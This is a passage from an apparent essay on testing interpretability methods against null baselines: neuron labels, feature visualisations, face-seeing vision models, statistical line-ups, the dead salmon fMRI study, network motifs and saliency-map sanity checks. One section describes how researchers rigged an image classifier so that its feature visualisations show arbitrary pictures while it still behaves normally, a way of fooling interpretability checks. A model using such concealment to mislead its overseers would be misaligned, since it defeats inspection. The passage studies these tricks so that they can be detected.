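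The Viking photographs may have been near such a peak. At 32 pixels across, the image of the hill could show eyes and a mouth, but not much detail that would contradict them. The peak may not occur with all kinds of images, though. White noise did about as well as photographs of nature in the drawing study by Göbel and colleagues, where people had longer to look and could draw anything.

### Reading neurons

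Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that looking at visualisations of a network can become a "Rorschach test for a researcher", after the psychological test in which people describe inkblots. They argue this but do not measure how often it happens. A version of Rieth's experiment could measure it by showing researchers sets of passages that most strongly activate a real neuron, mixed with sets chosen at random, and counting how often they write a confident label for a random set. The experiment would also need to measure how well they label the real neurons, because a researcher who never labels noise may never label anything.

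In the best-known case of misleading examples, the patterns people saw may have been real but specific to one dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The sentences from one dataset suggested one concept, and those from another dataset suggested a different one. This could happen with a neuron that responds to numbers. Its top ten sentences might all be about scores in a set of football reports, and about quantities in a cookbook. Either label would fit the examples it was based on but would be too narrow for the neuron, which responds to other numbers too.

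That result came from an old model and readers who saw only the strongest examples. The auto-interpretability score, a later method, would reveal the football mistake if the scoring passages came from more varied text. Language models now write many of the labels, and they may also read too much into a few examples.

Feature visualisation is meant to avoid having to choose a dataset. It starts with random pixels and gradually adjusts them to make one unit as active as possible. For a unit that recognises feathers, this may produce a picture full of feathery textures. But the picture that activates a unit most can be very unlike the pictures it normally responds to. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to static. If its activation measures how probable a picture is as static, a plain grey square activates it most, because grey is the most probable brightness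 for each pixel, even though real static is almost never grey everywhere.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations show anything. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an image classifier from 2015. One unit in the circuit distinguishes natural photographs from visualisations in progress with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passes on the signal from the original unit, such as the one for feathers, when the input is a photograph, but substitutes another signal during visualisation, so that the picture shows a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another classifier, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture without changing the accuracy.

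Few networks contain such a trap, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They compared the activations caused by a visualisation of a class, such as cats, with those caused by photographs of that class. On their scale, two photographs of the same class would score 1 and two photographs of different classes would score 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, so the activations for a cat visualisation were about as unlike those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose in the last third. A visualisation may still show correctly what the last layer responds to, but it is poor evidence of how the network recognises real cats.

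They also proved that a better way of finding the maximum can't fix this in general. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and we know exactly which pictures produce the two extremes. For any other picture, a guess of 0.5 is wrong by at most 0.5. Without strong further assumptions about the unit, no guess has a better guarantee, because another unit could share the same extremes and respond quite differently to other pictures. This is a worst case, and real units may be more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method for exploring but not for confirming, and looking at natural examples alongside the visualisations. However, they cite 2024 work by Nanfack and colleagues which found that people can manipulate the natural examples too.

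Anyone who sees the Mona Lisa in the altered network's visualisation is right about the picture, so none of this is quite pareidolia. Their only mistake is thinking that the unit detects the Mona Lisa in photographs. A blind test with random passages would not catch this mistake, because the reader has described the evidence correctly.

### Models that find people in blank patches

Neural networks can also detect faces that aren't there. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) showed vision models photographs of objects that look like faces and asked whether each face was human, animal, cartoon, alien or something else. They used 400 regions that human annotators had judged to be non-human. They then repeated the question with a background crop from the same photograph, the region cut into 64 shuffled tiles, and a patch of the region's average colour. The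 table shows the percentage of "human" answers from three of the models.

| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL reported human faces about equally often (first column), but the controls show that only LLaVA-1.5 was responding to the arrangement of the features. Qwen2-VL gave the same answer whether or not anything face-like was present. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 plain patches, it described a person in every one, for example "a person standing in a room with a white wall".

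The wording of the question mattered as much as it did for the human observers. When the prompt added that the crop might contain a face-like pattern, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 96.2% of the face-like regions and all the plain patches. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. But anyone who uses a model to label pictures or latents can include blank and shuffled inputs in the same way, with almost no extra work.

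### White noise in a vision transformer

In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in the activations themselves. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Lin and colleagues studied the last-layer keys in three generations of these models, DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from pictures without labels. Keys are lists of numbers that the attention heads use to compare patches.

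The test starts with a picture of white noise. Neighbouring patches of noise have nothing in common, so if their keys are similar, the similarity comes from the model. Lin and colleagues found the direction in which the keys varied most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. For each direction they wrote down the value for every patch, placed these values on a grid in the positions of the patches, and calculated a statistic called Moran's I:

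I = (N / W) × Σ wₐᵦcₐcᵦ / Σ cₐ²

Here cₐ is the value for patch *a* minus the average, and N is the number of patches. The weight wₐᵦ is 1 if patches *a* and *b* share an edge and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of these weights. The product cₐcᵦ is positive when two neighbours are on the same side of the average. On a grid of 28 by 28 patches, a map with one value on the left half and the opposite value on the right half has I = 0.96, and a chessboard pattern has I = −1. If the patches are unrelated, I should be close to zero, with an expected value of −1/(N − 1).

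Lin and colleagues counted a direction as coherent if I exceeded this average by at least 3/√N, which means a value above about 0.11 for this grid. This threshold is more than three standard deviations above the average, because the standard deviation of I for unrelated patches is smaller than 1/√N. They kept the leading directions up to the first one that failed. In the medium-sized models, this left 62 of 768 directions for DINOv2 and 13 for DINOv3. The leading maps for DINOv3 were smooth waves across the whole picture, with I between 0.96 and 1.

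They also measured how much of the response stayed the same across noise pictures. They averaged the responses to four pictures and compared this with the average for four others, since averaging should cancel out anything specific to one picture. The share that recurred was 0.20 for the medium-sized DINO, 0.75 for DINOv2 and 0.96 for DINOv3, which means DINOv3 responded to every noise picture in almost the same way.

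The pattern persists when the models see real photographs. The coherent directions make up 8% of the total in the medium-sized DINOv2 but account for 53% of the variance. In DINOv3 they make up 2% and account for 65%. This is a problem for methods that find objects by grouping patches with similar keys. Lin and colleagues ran one such method on 50 new noise pictures. It drew the same box on all 50 with DINOv3 and on 46 with DINOv2, while the boxes were scattered with DINO.

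To test whether these directions caused failures on photographs, Lin and colleagues scaled each one down until its variance on noise matched the median of the other directions. The table shows the percentage of photographs in a standard collection where the method's box overlapped a real object enough to count as correct.

| Medium-sized model | Unchanged | Coherent directions scaled down | Random directions scaled down |
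|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 47.7 | 65.4 | 39.9 |
| DINOv3 | 42.5 | 68.1 | 42.6 |

The older DINO scores 68.7 without any changes, so the adjustment closes nearly the whole gap. Scaling down the same number of random directions doesn't help, so the choice of directions matters. Across the models and datasets, the largest gains were 31.7 points for finding objects, 30.2 for picking out the most prominent region of a picture, and 59.9 for following objects through video.

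Lin and colleagues traced the effect to training in which the model has to predict the content of hidden patches. Of the models they measured, all 20 trained this way showed the effect strongly in the last layer, and the other four did not. They got the same result when they trained two small models that differed only in whether they had to predict hidden patches. They compare the effect to human pareidolia because the model has learned strong expectations about what a patch contains, and these expectations show when there is no evidence.

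The experiments support the claim about training better than the comparison. A wave that crosses the whole picture and hardly changes from one input to the next could also encode each patch's position. Another method, RASA, removes the directions that predict a patch's position. It raised the medium-sized DINOv3 from 42.5 to 56.0, about half of the gain in the table, but DINOv2 only from 47.7 to 49.6. Position may therefore account for much of the effect in DINOv3 but little of it in DINOv2. The damage also didn't depend on the pattern's shape. When Lin and colleagues added DINOv3's pattern to the keys of DINO, DINO became as bad at finding objects as DINOv3. It did just as much harm when they first shuffled the pattern across the patches so that no waves remained.

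The models still represented the objects. A classifier trained on DINOv3's activations scored 77.2% both before and after the adjustment, because training can find the useful directions even when the activations vary more along others. A researcher might therefore miss the pattern when using only probes, or could mistake it for something in the photograph when comparing patches directly.

A researcher who reports waves in DINOv3's activations is describing the network correctly, since anyone can measure the waves, but would be wrong to attribute them to the picture. Similarly, the face in the averaged noise from the human experiments was a real template that belonged to the observer. Giving noise to a trained network shows what the network adds to its input. To test whether an interpretability researcher is imposing a pattern, the noise has to go to the researcher, for instance as random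 passages or as activations from an untrained network.

Noise inputs can also test a proposed feature. If a latent labelled "dogs" is strongly active on white noise, the label is wrong or incomplete. Inactivity on noise is weaker evidence for the label, because noise is unlike anything in the training data and a network may process unnatural pictures quite differently from photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues found with visualisations. Lin and colleagues addressed this by using noise to find the directions and photographs to measure their effect.

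## How have other fields tested patterns that someone has seen?

Carlotto applied his terrain test to Mars without knowing how often natural ground would fail it. Statisticians, brain researchers and biologists have had similar trouble with patterns in their own data, but they can usually rerun the analysis on data that contain no pattern. Their methods and mistakes are therefore closer precedents for interpretability than anything in the dispute over Cydonia.

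### Picking the real chart out of a line-up

Statisticians often discover things by looking at charts. A scatterplot may seem to show two unexpected clusters, but a test chosen afterwards to fit them proves little. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, proposed testing the whole process of looking and described two procedures, the "Rorschach" and the "lineup". Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010), in *Graphical inference for infovis*, present both as protection against apophenia, the tendency to see patterns in random noise.

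The Rorschach measures how often a particular person sees structure where there is none. An administrator makes a series of charts from null data, for example by shuffling one column of a table to break any connection with the others. The analyst looks at each chart and reports anything that stands out. Every report is a false alarm, so the share of charts with a report is the analyst's false alarm rate across all kinds of pattern. An analyst who knew that every chart was null might become careless, so Buja and colleagues suggest having a computer insert the real chart with some fixed probability. The students who looked for faces in random blobs were in a similar position. Analysts can also look at null charts informally to learn what chance produces.

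The line-up tests the real chart. The researcher chooses a null model, generates 19 null datasets from it, and charts each one in the same way as the real data. A computer puts the real chart in a random place among them. A viewer who has never seen the real chart then picks the one that looks most different. If the real data also came from the null model, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real chart, so a correct pick has p = 0.05. This is the Monte Carlo test described earlier, with B = 19 and the viewer's judgement as the test statistic.

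The viewer doesn't have to name a pattern in advance, or even explain their choice. Any odd feature in any of the 20 charts could have attracted them, so the p-value allows for all the patterns they might have noticed. Crater and McDaniel needed a test like this for their mounds. The test works only once per person, because someone who has seen the real chart may recognise it.

More viewers can provide stronger evidence. If K people each have an independent 1 in 20 chance of picking the real chart, the probability that at least k of them do so is

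p = Σ C(K, j) × (1/20)ʲ × (19/20)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to K

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from K. Three correct picks out of five give p ≈ 0.001. But people's choices aren't independent if they notice the same things. Suppose five viewers with identical taste look at the same 20 charts. They will all pick the same one, so their agreement is worth no more than one person's choice. Giving each of them 19 new null charts helps, but it is then as if one person had looked at 95 null charts. Five correct picks would give p = 1/96, or about 0.01, whereas the formula gives 0.0000003.

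One example from Buja and colleagues resembles what happens with probes. They used a method that searches measurements of 3,571 genes from 72 leukaemia patients for the view in which the types of leukaemia look most separate. With so many genes and so few patients, a view that separates the types nearly always exists. Even after they shuffled the diagnoses, most of the charts showed separate groups. The chart with the real diagnoses showed the clearest separation, so the types probably do differ, but someone who saw only that chart could not have known how much of the separation came from the search.

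A line-up can also fail to detect a real difference. Another example compared wages across racial groups, with a smooth curve for each. Such curves tend to swing at the ends, where there are few data, and some null charts had larger swings than the real chart. Buja and colleagues suspected that many readers would pick one of those null charts, even though the instructions were to concentrate on the areas with more data.

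The null charts must also go through the same selection as the real one. People singled out the hill in the Viking photograph because it looked like a face, so viewers would probably pick it from a line-up with 19 ordinary hills even if it was natural. A fairer line-up would use the most face-like hill from each of 19 other regions of the same size.

In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) measured how well people perform by recruiting 443 people online, who made 7,974 judgements of 1,152 line-ups. The charts showed residuals, the gaps between the data and a fitted line. In each main line-up, one chart came from simulated data with a known defect, and the rest were null. Either the line had missed a curve, or the points were more widely scattered in some places than in others. Li and colleagues also used 36 line-ups made entirely of null charts to find out how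 people choose when there is nothing to find.

In the part of the experiment with evenly spread data, the standard test for curves detected 69% of them, while the viewers' combined judgement detected 32%. For uneven scatter, the figures were 76% and 56%. The viewers detected only one defect that the standard test missed. Li and colleagues consider the viewers' caution an advantage, because a standard test can reject a model over a defect too small to matter. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much harm the missed defects would do. One clear advantage of the viewers was that nobody had to tell them what kind of defect to look for. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, in which viewers did about as well as a standard test in simple cases and much better when contaminated data broke the test's assumptions.

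*Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) describes the line-up as well established. It also criticises charts that draw the real data in one colour and the null data in another, since the real data then stand out whether or not they are unusual.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Functional MRI scanners divide the brain into thousands of small boxes, called voxels, and record a signal related to blood flow in each one every few seconds. Researchers then test each voxel for a difference between conditions, such as looking at photographs and resting. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) ran this kind of test on a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to work out what each person was feeling. The photographs appeared in 10-second blocks, each followed by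 12 seconds of rest, and the scan took just under six minutes.

Of the 8,064 voxels tested, 16 passed the test for a response to the photographs at a threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. Noise alone would produce about eight (8,064 × 0.001). Sixteen is not so surprising, because the software had slightly blurred the images, as is normal, which makes neighbouring voxels tend to pass the test together.

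Bennett and colleagues then corrected for multiple comparisons in two ways. One limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive. The other limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. No voxels passed either test at the usual limit of 5%, or even at 25%. The Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to about 0.000006, but Bennett and colleagues explain in a longer article on the experiment that this correction is often too strict for brain scans, since neighbouring voxels are not separate pieces of evidence.

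Most brain imaging papers already made such corrections. Bennett and colleagues counted 347 out of 490 that did so in five journals in 2008, though only 9 out of 42 researchers did at one conference poster session. Researchers who skipped the correction often used a significance threshold such as 0.001 and ignored very small clusters, but the salmon's voxels had passed both filters. Bennett and colleagues also cite simulations in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum cluster of ten voxels nearly always produced a "finding" from random noise.

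The non-independence error is another statistical error in brain imaging, one that the salmon did not expose. Suppose a researcher selects the voxels whose activity correlates most strongly with people's anxiety, and then reports the average correlation in those voxels. Some of those voxels were selected partly by luck, so the average will be too high, even if every voxel has some real connection with anxiety. Bennett and colleagues note that correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix this error. The researcher could avoid it by selecting voxels with half of the data and measuring the correlation in the other half.

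Researchers can also misinterpret real brain activity, which a dead fish doesn't have. A region may become more active while a person does a task about emotions, but if it is also active in many other tasks, its activity is weak evidence that the person is thinking about emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this among the problems that neuroscientists faced after the salmon study, and argues that interpretability, too, needs more than a statistical correction.

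### Wiring patterns in a worm

A result can remain significant after correction and still be misleading if the null model is poor. In *Network Motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) looked for small wiring patterns that were unusually common in food webs, electronic circuits, gene networks and the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. They called these patterns motifs. One is the feed-forward loop, in which X connects to both Y and Z, and Y also connects to Z.

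Milo and colleagues counted how often each of the 212 possible patterns of three or four connected nodes appeared, and compared the counts with those in randomised networks. The usual way to make such a network is to pick two connections at random, such as U→V and X→Y, and swap their ends to get U→Y and X→V, unless either new connection already exists. After thousands of swaps the wiring is scrambled, but each node has as many incoming and outgoing connections as before. For patterns of four nodes, they also kept the number of each three-node pattern the same. Otherwise a four-node pattern might look special only because it contained a common three-node one.

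The table gives their results for the worm, using 252 neurons and 509 strong connections. The last column is the difference in standard deviations.

| Motif | Wiring | Count in the worm | Randomised networks | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward loop | X→Y, X→Z, Y→Z | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| Bi-fan | X→Z, X→W, Y→Z, Y→W | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |
| Bi-parallel | X→Y, X→Z, Y→W, Z→W | 227 | 35 ± 10 | 20 |

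With 212 patterns and a threshold of 0.01, about two should pass by chance, but these z-scores are too high for chance to be a likely explanation. Milo and colleagues suggested that the feed-forward loop might help process information, for example by responding only to signals that last. Gene networks, which also have to respond to outside signals, contain many of these loops too.

Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, pointed out a simpler explanation. Neurons in the worm tend to connect to their neighbours. If X is close to both Y and Z, then Y and Z are probably close to each other, so triangles will be common even if they do nothing useful. Swapping connections at random destroys both this closeness and any functional design, so the test cannot show which of the two produced the triangles.

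To demonstrate this, they placed 900 nodes on a grid and connected them at random, with nearby nodes more likely to be joined. Nothing in this procedure favoured any motif. Yet when they compared the result with 2,000 randomised versions, all three of the worm's motifs were significantly over-represented, with z-scores above 2. (Their randomised networks kept only the number of connections at each node, so this was an easier test for the four-node motifs than the original one.)

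They also grew networks by adding nodes that were more likely to connect to nodes that already had many connections. The feed-forward loop was more common than expected by chance when connections ran from older nodes to newer ones, and less common when their directions were random. Neither network had evolved, but a biologist might have concluded that evolution favoured the loop in the first and disfavoured it in the second.

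Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied on the same day in *Response to comment on "network motifs"*. In *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, two members of the group, Itzkovitz and Alon, later calculated what distance alone would produce, and their results don't fit the worm well. They compared the feed-forward loop with the feedback loop, in which X connects to Y, Y to Z, and Z back to X. There are eight ways to assign directions to the three sides of a triangle. Two make a feedback loop and six make a feed-forward loop, so if distance is all that matters, there should be three feed-forward loops for every feedback loop. The worm's full wiring has about 22 for every feedback loop.

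That still doesn't show that evolution selected the loop. Signals in a nervous system mostly travel from the senses to the muscles, and a network whose connections mostly run one way has few cycles. If each connection runs forward with probability f, a triangle is a feedback loop with probability f(1 − f). For f = 0.95 this is 0.0475, or about 20 feed-forward loops for every feedback loop.

Itzkovitz and Alon did consider models with a preferred direction, but these failed in another way. In some triangles, one pair of neurons is connected both ways, and the third neuron can send to both of them, receive from both, or receive from one and send to the other. If connections depended only on distance, the last kind would be twice as common as each of the others. With a strong preferred direction, it would be about 0.8 times as common as either. In the worm it is the rarest, 0.4 times as common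 as one of the other kinds and about two-thirds as common as the other. They concluded that geometry alone does not explain the motifs, but noted that unequal numbers of connections can also change some of these ratios. A better null model would preserve the distances, the direction of flow and each neuron's number of connections together.

A claim that a pattern is unusually common therefore needs to specify the null model. Milo and colleagues showed that the feed-forward loop is more common than in randomized networks with the same number of connections at each neuron. Testing whether it is more common than closeness and direction would produce requires a different null model. Neither comparison could establish that evolution selected the loop for its function. To test that, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues suggested checking whether the same motif controls the same function in many different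 organisms. Interpretability researchers who scramble a network's weights have a similar problem, because scrambling destroys everything training produced, not only the structure they claim to have found.

### A microprocessor with a known design

Nobody has a complete explanation of the worm's nervous system to check these methods against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried common neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the transistors as neurons and the games as behaviours.

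Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by studying what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time and checked which games would still start. Some transistors were essential for only one game, which could lead a neuroscientist to wrongly call one of them the "Donkey Kong transistor". These transistors perform small steps in operations such as addition, and disabling one stops only a single game if the other games don't need that step.

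A random baseline would not have prevented this mistake. Disabling that transistor stops Donkey Kong every time, so the effect would pass any test against chance. The error is in the label, much like calling a neuron that responds to all numbers a football score detector. Running many more programs on the chip would probably have exposed the error, since some unrelated program would have needed the same transistor.

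Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed. Neuroscientists find similar relationships in the visual system, but on the chip they reveal little about what the transistors do. Another method, which summarises the activity of all the transistors as a few shared patterns, did better. Some of its patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that controls reading from and writing to memory, both important parts of the design. But Jonas and Kording could recognise these patterns because they already knew the design. Overall, the methods found real structure in the data but did not reveal how transistors form logic gates, or how the gates form the larger units that do arithmetic and store numbers.

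A method that fails on the chip might still work on a brain, because brains and chips differ. A brain has no central clock, and it often keeps working after losing a single neuron, whereas one missing transistor can stop a whole program. But a neuroscientist who defends a method this way needs to show that it works on some other system with a known answer.

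## Do saliency maps and probes still give results on untrained networks?

Jonas and Kording tried their methods on a chip whose design they knew. Interpretability researchers can also try a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Such a network cannot recognise birds, so if the method produces an explanation of how it does, there is a problem with the method or with how people read its results.

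### Maps that outline the bird

A saliency map is an image marking the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier's output. People usually judge these maps by looking at them, much as they judged the Viking photographs. If a network labels a photograph "junco", a small bird, and the map shows the outline of a bird, a viewer will naturally conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

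The simplest kind is a gradient map. The classifier computes a score S for "junco" from the pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on, and the map shows, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

For a classifier with two pixels and the score S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the saliency map is (3, −2), because brightening the first pixel by one unit raises the score by 3 and brightening the second by one unit lowers it by 2. In a deep network these rates differ from picture to picture, but a computer can calculate all the rates for one picture together by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. The program then draws each number at the position of its pixel, often without its sign.

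Gradient maps tend to look grainy, and researchers have invented many alternatives. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several of them with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks abrupt changes in brightness. An edge detector needs no training and does not use the classifier, yet its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps and also seemed to highlight what was relevant to the classifier's answer. So a saliency map that looks right may contain no information about the network.

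Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and made the map again for the same picture. With Inception v3, an image classifier, they did this in 17 steps, from the output back to the input, until no trained weights were left. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal along the way. One of their measures of change was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from least to most important. It is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table shows the results for the main methods.

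| Method | How it makes the map | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the score for each pixel | Changed (pass) |
| GradCAM | Adds up the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by their average gradients | Changed (pass) |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients while the picture fades in from a blank one, then multiplies by the pixel values | Mixed |
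| Guided Backprop | Gradient, but discards negative values at each step backwards | No change (fail) |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop | No change (fail) |

In the mixed cases, the bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had become random. The rank correlation also stayed well above zero when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the numbers. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Training had affected which pixels counted for "junco" and which counted against it, but someone looking at the shape of the bird would not have noticed this.

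The second test kept the same architecture but trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training pictures while doing no better than guessing on new ones. Their Gradient and GradCAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the answer. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if an explanation stays the same after someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses in a set of CT scans, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

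### Where the outline comes from

When a saliency method multiplies the gradients by the input, the outline in the map comes from the picture. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the map can be nonzero only on the digit, whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a picture by random numbers in place of gradients, and the structure of the picture dominated the result.

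Plain gradients can also trace edges without any training, as a very small network shows. Suppose it slides a filter of 3 × 3 random weights over the picture, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. Each pixel away from the border falls under nine positions of the filter, and its gradient is

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₉w₉

where each *w* is one of the filter's weights, and each *a* is 1 if the filter's result at that position was positive and 0 if it was not. In an evenly lit area, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so the *a*'s are all 1 or all 0 and every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are 1 and others 0, and the gradient is different. The map therefore shows the edges of the picture for almost any random filter. Deeper networks are more complicated, and Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that a similar principle may apply to them.

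The photograph contained a bird, so an observer can correctly see one in such a map, but this isn't a result of the network's training.

### Is the test fair?

A saliency map may look the same for a trained and an untrained network because the correct map is the same for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A good map of a trained network should therefore highlight the digit, and a good map of a random network may well do so too.

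Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the maps of trained and random networks ought to differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the one that belonged to a certain group of five classes. With both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient, the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's maps highlighted both objects. Yona and Greenfeld mostly judged example maps by eye, the practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned about, but here they knew the correct answer in advance. The result is good evidence that Guided Backprop depends on the weights at least sometimes. It doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph of one bird, because that map would look much the same whether or not the network was trained.

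The randomisation test can also be too easy to pass. A program that drew new random noise each time, without looking at the network, would pass because its maps would be completely different before and after randomisation. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that uninformative noise gets close to the best possible score under a common measure of similarity between maps. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, which may be part of the reason they did well on the test.

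Binder and colleagues' other main objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the trained lower layers respond strongly to a fisherman's hat and hardly at all to the lake behind him, random layers above them will usually pass this difference on. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, but the activations in one are ten times as large. When a unit in the next layer adds them up with random weights, the smaller activations contribute the larger total only about 6% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, so randomising that layer may barely change the output, in which case a faithful map should barely change either.

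These problems may explain a conflict between two kinds of test. Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each map rated most important and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Blurring the regions picked by Guided Backprop lowered the score more than blurring those picked by the plain gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backprop had done worst at the randomisation test. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether weights affect a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes if one keeps the signs of the attributions.

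None of these critics disputes that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. Their objections concern how much the explanation should change when the network is randomised, which depends on the task, which layers are randomised and how similarity is measured.

### Saliency maps in 2026

Researchers still use the test, usually as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both of Adebayo's checks necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses weight randomisation as a complementary diagnostic and cites Binder's objections.

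*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, applied the randomisation test to 40 pictures from four apple classes. Randomising the final classification layer changed the GradCAM maps substantially, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between the old and new maps. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture, the correlation was 0.75, and it was 0.81 after the next block of layers was randomised too. *FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map, independently of what the classifier learned. That conclusion may be too strong, because the correlation fell to 0.32 when the randomisation reached the middle layers, so the map evidently depended on trained weights there. Randomising only the top layers did not reveal this dependence, as Binder and colleagues would predict.

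Whether a saliency map seems to change when the weights are randomised can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared a vision transformer's built-in explanation before and after randomising all the weights. The cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, was 0.963, so the map seemed barely changed. But the two maps shared only 10.9% of the patches in their top tenth, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and fairly even. For example, (5, 6) and (6, 5) have a similarity of 0.98, although the order of the two patches is reversed.

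A saliency map can also lose information that was present in the calculation behind it. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass that produces a map as a set of weighted paths from the output to the pixels. For one method on a vision transformer, the maps from the trained and fully randomised networks still had a rank correlation of 0.454, ignoring signs, but the paths differed about as much as those of two unrelated random networks. The method therefore responded to the weights, but the difference disappeared when it added up the paths that ended at each pixel, so the method still fails when people see only the map.

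Other recent work compares maps directly with a random baseline, which avoids the question of how much a map should change. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) wanted maps that could serve as evidence when a website rejects a customer's photograph as AI-generated. They deleted the region each map highlighted and checked whether the detector's score fell further than when they deleted random regions. Their controls also included a blob in the centre of the picture and an edge map.

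No map beat the random one with an early version of the detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. With a better detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random map on edited photographs and 8 did on fully generated ones. The central blob and the edge map never beat it. So some saliency maps contain information about a network that an edge detector lacks, but the same method may fail when the network hardly responds to the picture. Kuturin and colleagues add that failing to beat the random map at their sample size doesn't prove a map contains no information, and that beating it isn't enough to make a map a faithful explanation. The blob did much better at locating the edited region, where it roughly matched their best map, presumably because edits are often near the middle.

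A baseline can discredit a measure of faithfulness as well as a saliency map. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared eleven methods on eight networks. On one measure of faithfulness, every method's average fell within the range that noise would produce, and a test for any difference among the methods gave p = 0.57, so ranking the methods by this measure would have reflected only noise.

### How a probe can succeed on random activations

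A probe has an accuracy score on held-out examples, so nobody has to judge it by eye. But probes also do well on randomised models, as Belinkov reported, because a random layer seldom destroys the information in its input. If "France" and "Italy" go in as different lists of numbers, they will almost certainly come out as different lists, and a probe can learn which list goes with which label.

Even a linear probe can memorise labels. BERT, the early language model from the football example, represents each token with 768 numbers. If the lists of numbers for 768 words are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a linear probe can perfectly reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of those words, even one decided by coin flips. Random lists are almost certain to meet this condition. Testing the probe on held-out sentences is only a partial safeguard, because they mostly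 contain the same words, and a probe that has memorised "France" as a noun will label it correctly in every new sentence.

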